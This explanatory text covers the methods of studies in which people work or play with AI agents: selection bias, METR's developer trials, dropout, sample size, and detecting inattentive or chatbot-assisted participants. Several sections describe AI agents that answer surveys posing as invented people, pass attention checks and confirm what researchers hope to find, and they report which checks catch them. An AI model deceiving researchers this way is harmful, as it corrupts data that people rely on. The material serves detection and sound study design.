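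The comparison is biased even for the people who took part if each agent is tested with a different kind of participant. If the researchers had tested A with students and B with online workers, A would have led by 30 points, but 20 of those points would have come from the difference between the two groups. Randomly assigning people to agents prevents this bias, as does having everyone play with both.

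In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested an Overcooked agent that adapts to a partner using records of their last few games together. Each of the 36 participants played eight rounds with it and eight with each of three other agents. Half the participants named the new agent as the best, while the other three agents got eight, five and five votes. Because every participant played with all four agents, no agent had an easier set of partners.

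The sample had 27 men and nine women, and only seven people had played the commercial Overcooked game. The vote totals alone, with 18 of 36 votes for the new agent, are compatible with very different results in other samples. If all nine women chose the new agent, then only nine of the 27 men did, and a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have given it about 67% of the votes. If none of the women chose it, it would have received about 33% in such a sample. Its share must be between 38% and 62% among the 29 people new to the game, but could be anywhere from 0% to 100% among the seven experienced players. The study therefore provides evidence about beginners but little evidence about regular players.

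Participants also described the new agent in very different ways. Wang and colleagues counted nine comments that mentioned it adapting and 13 complaints about its behaviour. One person called it the best robot to work with, while another felt that it ignored their style of play and blocked their way.

### Which differences between people matter

Experience with the task has the clearest effect in these games. In the 2021 Hanabi study, for example, the dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players.

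Differences by country, age or gender are harder to establish in studies of this size. If 36 participants divide evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' vote shares can reach 33 percentage points. A study that finds no significant difference between younger and older players may have too few of each. An apparent difference can also be an accident of a small sample, as the gender difference among Jiang and colleagues' 30 participants may be.

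Demographic traits can also have very little effect, as they did on the consistency of the PluriHarms ratings. A sample balanced by age and income may therefore still be unbalanced in other ways that matter, so researchers should also record how often participants have done the task before and how much they use AI.

### Where participants come from

The usual pools differ in ways that researchers can anticipate, although any particular sample may be an exception:

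| Pool | Skill at the task | Motivation | Experience with AI | Repeated participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students | Often beginners, similar in age and education | Course credit or modest pay | Often high | May know the laboratory's earlier studies |
| Online platform workers | Mixed | Pay, which can reward finishing quickly | Mixed | High, since many take studies regularly |
| Hobby players | High in their own game | Enjoyment and a wish to win | May know the game's existing bots | Can play one agent hundreds of times |
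| Domain experts | High | Interest in the problem, or high pay | Varies widely | The same few people may be in demand for many studies |
| Staff of the laboratory | Often high | May want the project to succeed | High | May have tested earlier versions |

Online platforms can quickly supply a large, varied sample, but they also attract some fraudulent and automated respondents. Hobby players are the best choice for testing whether an agent can beat strong opponents, but their reactions are a poor guide to whether newcomers will enjoy playing with it.

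Cost often determines who takes part. For the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials of people working with AI (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Students may gain more than lawyers would from an AI that supplies basic legal knowledge, or less if they can't spot its mistakes. Researchers would need to include at least some lawyers to find out which.

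Staff are convenient for finding bugs before a study begins, but they know too much to represent users. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a survey on AI use, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit. Staff at a company that sells the agent could easily give estimates that are too high.

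### METR's first trial with programmers

Those earlier findings came from a trial that METR later tried to repeat, when developers had become much harder to recruit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which studied 16 open-source developers. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large projects. They chose experienced developers because most earlier research had found that AI helps less experienced workers more. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

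Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked.

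Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the trial, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers cannot explain the slowdown. The choice of participants does limit how widely the result applies, since people who know a large program well may gain less from an assistant than newcomers. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues do not claim that their result applies to other kinds of programming or to later AI systems.

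### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and lower pay of $50 an hour. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
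|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Returning developers seem to have gained more than new ones, but a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the true effect were the same in both groups. The change from +19% to −18% isn't a clean measure of AI progress either, because the second figure doesn't include six of the original 16 developers.

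METR (2026) calls the new data from its trial an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the least likely to join.

Developers who joined could still withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

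Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes and two take 20, so the average falls to 80 minutes, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will show a saving of only 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The 5% is accurate for the eight submitted tasks but understates the saving across all ten.

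The lower pay probably made both problems worse. A developer who finds working without AI tedious might do it for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut was a lesser one. Since both changed between the trials, the results cannot show how much each contributed.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. This is a more serious problem than withholding tasks, because it makes the two sets of completed tasks different. For example, if half of all tasks take one hour by hand, half take five, and AI saves 20% on each, the true averages are 3 hours without AI and 2.4 with it. But if developers abandon half of the five-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average for tasks finished without AI falls to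 2.33 hours, and AI appears to slow people down slightly. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts, as Becker and colleagues did in the first trial, would remove some of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that turned out longer than forecast.

The recorded times also had problems. Developers often worked on one task while an agent worked on another, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI.

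METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, and that developers gained more in early 2026 than in early 2025. An underestimate is plausible, since refusals and withheld tasks both remove cases where people expect large gains, but its size is much harder to determine. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

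TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the cases with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large saving and does not offer the figure as a best guess. The true saving could still be larger, because the gains on the missing tasks may have exceeded any in the data, as with the task that would take two hours instead of 20.

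### How METR could redesign the trial

METR is considering six other ways to measure the effect of AI on programmers. Each solves part of the problem:

| Approach | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI for a short time | The keenest AI users may still refuse, and short trials leave out long projects |
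| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their own work |
| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | Developers have less reason to sort tasks by how much AI would help | More people may refuse to join, and differences in skill no longer cancel out |
| Records of ordinary AI use | The data include people who would refuse a trial | People who use AI more may differ in other ways |
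| Questionnaires | People can take part without giving up AI | Their estimates can be badly wrong |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Researchers need no participants | The results do not measure how much AI helps a person |

Questionnaires look like a weak replacement for trials. Developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, even though they had just worked both with and without it. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people refuse to take part or which tasks they withhold, and METR learned about the selection problem partly from them.

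A short trial with a fixed task and high pay would address the most problems at once. METR has since tried a version in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

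This removes the main reason for refusing and makes it impossible to withhold tasks, but the trial can no longer measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. That doesn't matter to a company choosing between two assistants, because its employees will use one of them anyway. The result also comes from a single task whose outcome is easy to measure, so the advantage could be smaller in work where people spend most of their time deciding what to do.

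### Skill with AI, and AI use in the comparison group

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 had met similar problems in fields including biology and medicine. They described 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, most of them recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. The interviews also have a selection problem, because only 16 of the 53 people the team approached agreed to take part, and only one of those 16 worked at an AI company.

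Many practitioners worried about how quickly people's skill with AI changes. A person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and much more after six months of practice. Repeating a study later with the same people can therefore give a different result even if the AI has not changed. A single study can also give misleading results if the more skilled users all happen to be assigned to the same agent.

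Training everyone beforehand makes participants more alike in how well they can use the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives the example of people who don't know they can upload a picture of a laboratory experiment and ask the AI for help. Training suits a study of what people could achieve with an AI at its best. It is less suitable for predicting what happens on the first day after release, when most users will have had no training.

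When a study compares people with and without AI, some of those assigned to work without it may use it anyway. One practitioner noted that this is less of a problem in drug trials, where people who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Suppose people score 50 without AI and 70 with it, but 40% of the comparison group secretly use it. That group then averages 58, and the apparent benefit falls from 20 points to 12. Higher bonuses encourage people to take the task seriously, but they also give the comparison group a stronger reason to cheat.

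To keep the comparison group from using AI, the practitioners suggested blocking AI websites, lending people restricted laptops and monitoring what they do. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Some would then exclude those who had broken the rules. Excluding them is risky if they found the task hardest, because the remaining comparison group would then be more able, on average, than the group with AI.

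It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and report the 12 points as the effect of *giving people access*. If 40% of the comparison group admit under the amnesty that they used AI, and everyone in the other group used it, the groups differed in AI use by 60 percentage points. Dividing 12 by 0.6 gives the full 20-point effect of using AI. This works only if people answer honestly and AI helps those who cheat as much as it helps everyone else.

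### Choosing participants and reweighting the results

Researchers can prevent many of these problems by deciding, before they recruit anyone, which people the result should describe. *Screening* excludes people outside that group. A study of experienced Hanabi players could require a minimum number of past games. Screening people before they meet an agent narrows the claim without biasing the comparison, but removing them afterwards can narrow the claim and also bias the comparison.

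*Quotas* set how many people to recruit from each group, such as 80 beginners and 20 experienced players. Researchers can then assign agents at random within each group, so that each agent is tested with the same mix of people. A quota ensures that the sample has enough beginners, but the beginners who volunteer may still be keener on games than those who don't. Simulated users are a poor substitute for a missing group because they imitate some groups badly.

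If the sample has already ended up with the wrong mix, researchers can *reweight* it. Suppose 100 people choose between agents A and B, and 70 of them are experienced players. Among the agent's future users, only 20% will be experienced:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of future users | Weight per person | Choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 30% | 80% | 80 / 30 = 2.67 | 70% |
| Experienced players | 70% | 20% | 20 / 70 = 0.29 | 20% |

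In the sample, A gets 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35% of the votes. After reweighting, it gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, so the preferred agent changes from B to A.

The new figure is less precise because it depends mostly on 30 beginners. Its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so B could still be the favourite among future users. With a quota of 80 beginners and 20 experienced players, the same number of participants would have given a margin of about nine points.

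Reweighting also assumes that the beginners in the sample resemble the beginners outside it. It could not correct the results of METR's second trial, because developers who refuse to work without AI probably differ from those who accept, even if they have the same age and experience. It also cannot account for a group with no members in the sample.

A company about to release an agent may not need to recruit participants. Companies often introduce products in stages, and one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of this. If the company chooses at random who gets the agent first, it can compare those people with customers who are still waiting. The sample then consists of actual customers, including those who would never sign up for a study.

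### Reporting who drops out

The people who finish a study may not be representative of those who started it. METR found this problem with unfinished tasks, but it also affects estimates of how hard tasks are for people. METR measures an AI model's abilities by how long the tasks it can complete take humans, and it based those times on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also took failed human attempts into account, which raised the estimated task lengths by 28–47%.

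In co-play studies, a bad agent can drive away the people who dislike it most. Suppose researchers assign 60 people to each of two agents and ask them to rate it from 1 to 7 at the end:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 60 | 60 |
| Left before the end | 18 | 6 |
| Finished | 42 | 54 |
| Average rating from those who finished | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Average if everyone who left would have given a 2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

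Agent A has a slightly higher average rating among those who finished, but B's would be higher if the people who left were unhappy. The researchers don't know how those people would have rated the agents, but they can calculate the averages as if all of them had given a 1, and again as if all had given a 7. A's average could be anywhere from 3.8 to 5.6 and B's from 4.4 to 5.0, so the researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which agent people like more.

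If 30% of the people assigned to agent A drop out and only 10% of those assigned to agent B do, an overall dropout rate of 20% hides the difference. Researchers should report dropout for each agent as a result in its own right. They should also say when people left, because someone who quits during the instructions has not reacted to the agent. A short question on leaving, such as whether the person had a technical problem or was not enjoying the game, can help explain the difference.

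If each person plays with several agents, researchers should record which agent people were playing with when they left, because an analysis limited to those who played with every agent will leave out people who quit because they found one unbearable. Studies with several human players in each game should report how many groups they lost, as well as how many people.

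## Finding inattentive, automated and AI-assisted responses

Even when no participants drop out of a study, some answers may not reflect what participants think. Some participants don't pay attention, some misunderstand the task, some ask a chatbot for answers, and some have a program complete the whole study. Researchers need to tell these problems apart because clearer instructions will help participants who misunderstand the task but not those who aren't paying attention.

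| Problem | Signs in the game log | Signs in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Long idle periods, aimless or repeated moves | The same answer to every item, including items with opposite meanings |
| Misunderstanding | Plenty of activity towards the wrong goal, such as cooking soups but never serving them | Wrong answers about the rules, comments that describe a different task |
| Help from a chatbot | Often none in a fast game, pauses before moves in a turn-based one | Pasted text, long and polished comments that resemble one another |
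| A program working alone | Unusually regular timing, near-identical sessions from several accounts | Answers that appear without normal typing, responses to text that people can't see |

Many of these signs are ambiguous. Someone who stands still in an Overcooked kitchen may be distracted, may not know which key picks up an onion, or may have a partner that does all the work. A solo practice game helps rule out confusion about the controls, because a person who cooked well alone knows how to use them. Changing an answer when asked again is also poor evidence of inattention, since people can answer sincerely while being unsure.

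### Attention and comprehension checks

An attention check asks for a particular response, such as "choose 'disagree' on this line", to see whether the participant is reading. A comprehension check asks about the task, for example how many onions go into a soup.

People often fail attention checks, even in a laboratory. The 2015 tutorial *Conducting perception research over the internet* describes a laboratory study in which 46% of participants missed an instruction to click a small circle instead of answering on a scale. The study reproduced two classic results only when the researchers excluded those participants. In a second study, participants had to repeat the check until they passed, and those who had failed at first then performed like everyone else. Researchers can therefore have participants who fail a check repeat it instead of excluding them.

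Researchers designed these checks to catch human error. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that language models can follow complex instructions and pass simple checks. But the checks still catch some people who use chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded how they typed and pasted. Only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answered the same question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The suspected users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not significant. Excluding the fastest participants would therefore not have removed them.

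### Why some bad answers do more harm than others

Random answers pull a measured preference toward an even split. Suppose 70% of attentive participants prefer agent A to agent B, but 10% of the sample choose at random. A's share is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. The researchers would need about 58 participants instead of 47 to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. On average, random answers can shrink A's lead but not reverse it.

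Inattentive answers that favor one option can make the less preferred agent appear to win. Suppose 52% of participants prefer agent A to agent B, but 10% of participants, regardless of preference, pick whichever agent the questionnaire lists first. If B always comes first, A gets 0.9 × 52% = 46.8% and appears to lose. If those 10% had answered at random instead, A would have received 51.8% and kept its lead. Recruiting more participants makes it easier to detect a lead that random answers have shrunk, but it also makes a false lead look more certain.

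Varying the order of the options solves this problem, but it doesn't help when careless answers favour one option for another reason. Suppose 1% of users have seen an agent insult them, and 5% of participants tick "yes" to everything. The study will report that about 6% have seen an insult. Something similar may have happened in 2020, when an online study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), attempts to replicate the study revealed serious problems with data quality.

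AI-assisted answers can also bias results in one direction. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific and concluded that about 9% had probably taken answers from AI or another outside source. Those people scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. In simulations, this much undetected help shrank effects by 10% and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%. If one agent's group contained more of these people than another's, that agent would appear to make its users more capable.

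Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that suspicious responses shifted an average in real survey data. They asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed tests for AI and 1.04 among those who passed. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older recruitment platform, the average was 2.33, well above the 0.86 from people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. A gap was especially likely on this question because people who use AI on surveys have a reason to approve of it. The same responses might have shifted the average much less on an unrelated question, such as one about drones.

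### The dispute over how common the problem is

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys as an invented person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and produce answers that confirmed it, which would amount to an automated demand effect. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

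Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood confuses people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that operate on a recruitment platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated a program of the second kind. A program of the third kind would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid the platform's checks for coordinated activity. Rothschild and colleagues add that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't test the central claims. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

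Others argue that people cause most bad data. A team led by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, invited MTurk respondents suspected of being bots to video interviews. The team met real people, who often spoke little English and took surveys for the money. When the team showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the problematic respondents used the Indian name. These studies are strong evidence about suspected bots at the time, but they ran from 2018 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about suspected bots today.

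Several teams have measured the problem more recently. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, which used the company's own detector. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine the detector. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more directly by matching people's ChatGPT histories with the times they took studies.

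| Study | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | A submission with an answer that ChatGPT gave or helped to give | Prolific 1.0% |
| Gordon's study, in Retraction Watch | A response that the detector judged unlikely to be human | 12 companies together under 1%, MTurk about 16% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | A person who failed any of five tests for AI | Prolific 6.0%, MTurk 41.0% |
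| Xu and Malkin | A person who pasted text in a suspicious pattern or admitted using AI | Prolific 8%, MTurk 83.7% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | A person whose keystrokes did not match the submitted text | Prolific about 9% |

MTurk did worst in every study that included it, and Amazon stopped accepting new customers there at the end of July 2026. The Prolific figures conflict less than they seem to. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged 12 of 200 people, but their tests also flagged 2.4% of people tested in person, so about five of the 12 could be false alarms. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50. Participants are also more likely to use a chatbot in surveys with written answers than in the average study.

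### What the ChatGPT histories reveal

Sehgal and colleagues studied 712,930 submissions that 408 Prolific workers made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. A language model read every exchange that overlapped with a study and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. It identified 7,100 such submissions (1.0%), and the rate did not rise over the three years.

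Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them (21 people) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. A typical study may therefore contain almost no assisted answers, while one that attracts a few such heavy users contains many. Assistance was also more common in studies that paid more and took longer, as co-play studies often do.

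Researchers paid the workers for 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, researchers had made a payment decision on 60 assisted submissions, and they paid for all of them. Workers therefore risk little by using AI, but researchers may still have noticed it. Xu and Malkin, for example, paid everyone, including people they suspected. Researchers can also pay a participant and leave the answers out of the analysis.

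The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues saw only the workers' ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than the average worker does. The researchers also could not see whether people submitted what ChatGPT wrote. In a check of 100 submissions, the language model agreed with a human reader 88% of the time. All the data come from one platform with a good reputation and predate the newest survey-taking programs.

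### A test of nine survey-taking programs

Low rates may not last if programs become cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents that take surveys. Each agent completed the same survey 40 times, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific. Three agents used only free software on the researchers' own computer, so each extra survey cost only electricity. The others cost $0.04 to $1.81 per survey.

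Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no check caught all of them reliably, and some checks caught none. The most effective check caught every agent at least once, but it caught one agent in only 3% of its runs and another in all of them. The free and commercial agents tended to fail different checks. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The free agents' timing was more humanlike than the commercial agents' timing, but their writing was less so.

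The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of written answers. The researchers measured how far an agent's writing was from people's by turning each text into hundreds of numbers. A distance added up over that many numbers tends to be larger than a distance for a single response time, unless the measure corrects for this. The distance also describes the average difference between groups, so it does not show how reliably a researcher could classify one short comment. The test used one survey, in January and February 2026, and nobody tuned the agents to avoid the checks.

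Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had more success with a combination of five tests, which caught every commercial agent that worked alone and all six programs that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. But the tests never caught a program built by another expert who knew what they were. That program cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so nobody would profit from it at that price. Still, its success is a good reason to vary the checks and keep them private until data collection ends.

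If few participants are programs, even good tests will mostly flag humans. Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are programs, and the tests catch all ten but have a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. They will also flag about 24 people, so roughly seven in ten of those flagged will be human. Excluding these 24 people will do little harm to the data unless they differ from the other people in the study, but refusing to pay them would be unfair.

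### Do these findings apply to co-play studies?

None of these studies measured how often participants use AI in co-play studies. A program that replaces a participant in such a study has to both play the game and answer questions, which was difficult for language models in early 2025. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a range of models control a cook in a version of Overcooked that ran at four steps per second. Small models acted quickly but badly, and models that reasoned at length were too slow. The best of these models scored 46 points alone, compared with 65 for a simple rule-based program.

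But the same team largely overcame the delay by having a rule-based program make the moves while a language model adjusted its strategy. Newer agents have also completed timed experiments. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues suggested that bots may already have entered one of their own datasets, based on patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), they accepted a critic's argument that those patterns did not prove bots had taken part, but they recorded bots completing three typical kinds of experiment.

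*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take online experiments, found that agents can complete a task without reproducing the patterns that people reliably show. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* (2026) reports that one agent did produce human-like behaviour on a reaction-time task, but its developers had refined it for that test. Someone who wants easy money has little reason to put that much work into a single task when a general survey program can earn money from thousands of studies.

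Game logs should help researchers catch participants who try to use an AI agent. In *FP-Agent* (2026), behaviour on a web page distinguished seven AI agents from people better than technical details of the browser did. An Overcooked log records far more behaviour than a questionnaire, although no published test shows how well it would reveal AI agents.

Participants can get help from AI more easily in turn-based games. A Hanabi player has time to ask a chatbot which card to play, and a Go player can copy moves from KataGo. A study that pits people against an agent would then be comparing two programs. Researchers should supervise the games if there is a large prize for winning.

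The questionnaire after a game is as vulnerable to AI-assisted answers as any other survey. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of the assisted submissions involved help with a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. Someone can play honestly for 20 minutes and then ask a chatbot to explain which partner was better. To check for this, researchers can ask participants for a sentence about a particular moment and compare it with the game log. If a participant complains that the agent kept blocking the pot, the log should contain at least a few collisions near the pot.

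Suspicion can affect the data even when no participant uses AI. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that people may behave differently if they suspect that a supposed human partner is an AI. This matters when human pairs serve as a benchmark, because the bargaining study showed how much a label can change people's behaviour. Prominent warnings about AI could increase this suspicion.

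### Exclusion rules fixed in advance

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study also shows why researchers should set their exclusion rules before they see the data. They recruited 71 students, who each played two games with each of four agents in one of two kitchens and ranked the agents. Two of the researchers then checked the data and watched recordings of the games for abnormal behaviour, such as a complete lack of cooperation. They excluded three students for missing data or passive play, leaving 68.

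Excluding three people can change the result of a study this small. The researchers gave an agent four points for each first place, three for each second, and so on down to one for last. In one kitchen, 32 people gave 89 points to the full version of the new agent and 95 to a version without one of its components. If all three excluded people had played in that kitchen and had ranked the full version first and the other last, the full version would have won by 101 points to 98.

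Nothing suggests that the researchers chose the exclusions to get a result, and this one went against their full design. But "passive" is a judgement, and someone who watches the recordings can also see how the agent performed. Participants may stop cooperating because they are bored or because the agent keeps getting in their way. Excluding those who stopped because of the agent removes evidence against it.

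Researchers can avoid most of this by basing exclusions on what people do before they meet an agent. The thresholds here are examples that a pilot study would have to adjust:

| Rule | Example | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Participants get three attempts at four questions about the rules, with an explanation after each mistake | A hard test removes beginners, so the result no longer describes them |
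| Minimum activity | Participants must deliver at least one soup in a two-minute solo practice game | Idle time during games with an agent is a result, not a reason for exclusion |
| Duplicate accounts | Only the first session from each person counts | People in one household or university can share an internet address |
| AI use | Researchers exclude questionnaire answers that fail two different kinds of check | Chatbot-written comments don't make the game data invalid |

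Shared addresses are a useful warning but weak evidence about any one participant. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of MTurk participants had closely related addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts, and no Prolific participants did. But everyone in a university laboratory may also have a related address.

Preventing AI use is better than excluding people later, but the obvious methods have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody for using it, compared with four of 50 when they made no such request. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the request is easy to add. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is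 also unreliable, since none of the flagged participants on Prolific admitted it.

When a problem doesn't fit any rule, someone who doesn't know which agent the participant played with, and hasn't seen the score or ratings, should decide whether to exclude the participant. Researchers should report how many people each rule removed for each agent, and give the main result with and without those people. Readers can then see whether, for example, putting three people back in the sample changes which agent is preferred.

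## How many participants, agents and games are enough

Putting three people back into a sample can change which agent wins only if the study is small or the agents are nearly tied. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can work out how large a study needs to be. The size depends on the smallest difference they want to detect, how much people, agents and games vary, and whether the claim is about particular agents or the methods used to train them.

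### One choice per person

In the simplest study, each participant plays with agents A and B and then chooses one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. If a share p of the population prefers A, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about this many participants:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. If 60% of people prefer A, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 people. The last column of the table uses a stricter significance level, which some researchers recommend for new claims.

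| True share preferring A | Participants at the 5% level | Participants at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 783 | about 1,330 |
| 60% | about 194 | about 330 |
| 65% | about 85 | about 145 |
| 70% | about 47 | about 80 |

Halving A's lead over an even split roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. Ties increase it further: if a quarter of the participants have no preference and the researchers exclude them, the study needs about 259 people to get 194 choices.

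The calculation assumes that the participants resemble the people the claim is about. Recruiting more people from the same pool does not reduce selection bias.

### Why small studies exaggerate

If 55% of people prefer agent A and a team tests 30 people, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at least 21 of them (70%) choose the same agent. Any significant result in favor of A would therefore overestimate the preference by at least 15 percentage points.

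About 7% of such studies will find a significant preference for A. In those studies A will get 72% of the votes on average, which overstates its lead over an even split more than fourfold. Another 0.5% of studies will find a significant preference for B, with at least 21 people choosing it, so about one in 15 significant results will favour the wrong agent. With 783 people, a share of about 54% is enough for significance, so a significant estimate can be close to the truth.

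*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, while a study with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time and, when it does, overestimates the preference by more.

They also reviewed 41 papers from a 2019 language-processing conference in which people rated the outputs of AI systems. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 outputs. They estimated that this design has too little power unless the systems differ by at least a fifth of the rating scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Even if raters and outputs vary little, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take ten or more raters per output.

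If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published differences will be too large on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Small samples and selective reporting are two likely reasons.

Card and colleagues advise against calculating a study's power afterwards from the observed difference, as researchers sometimes do. A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 will always appear to have had about 50% power, whatever the true difference, so the calculation gives no information beyond the p-value.

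### Several answers from the same person

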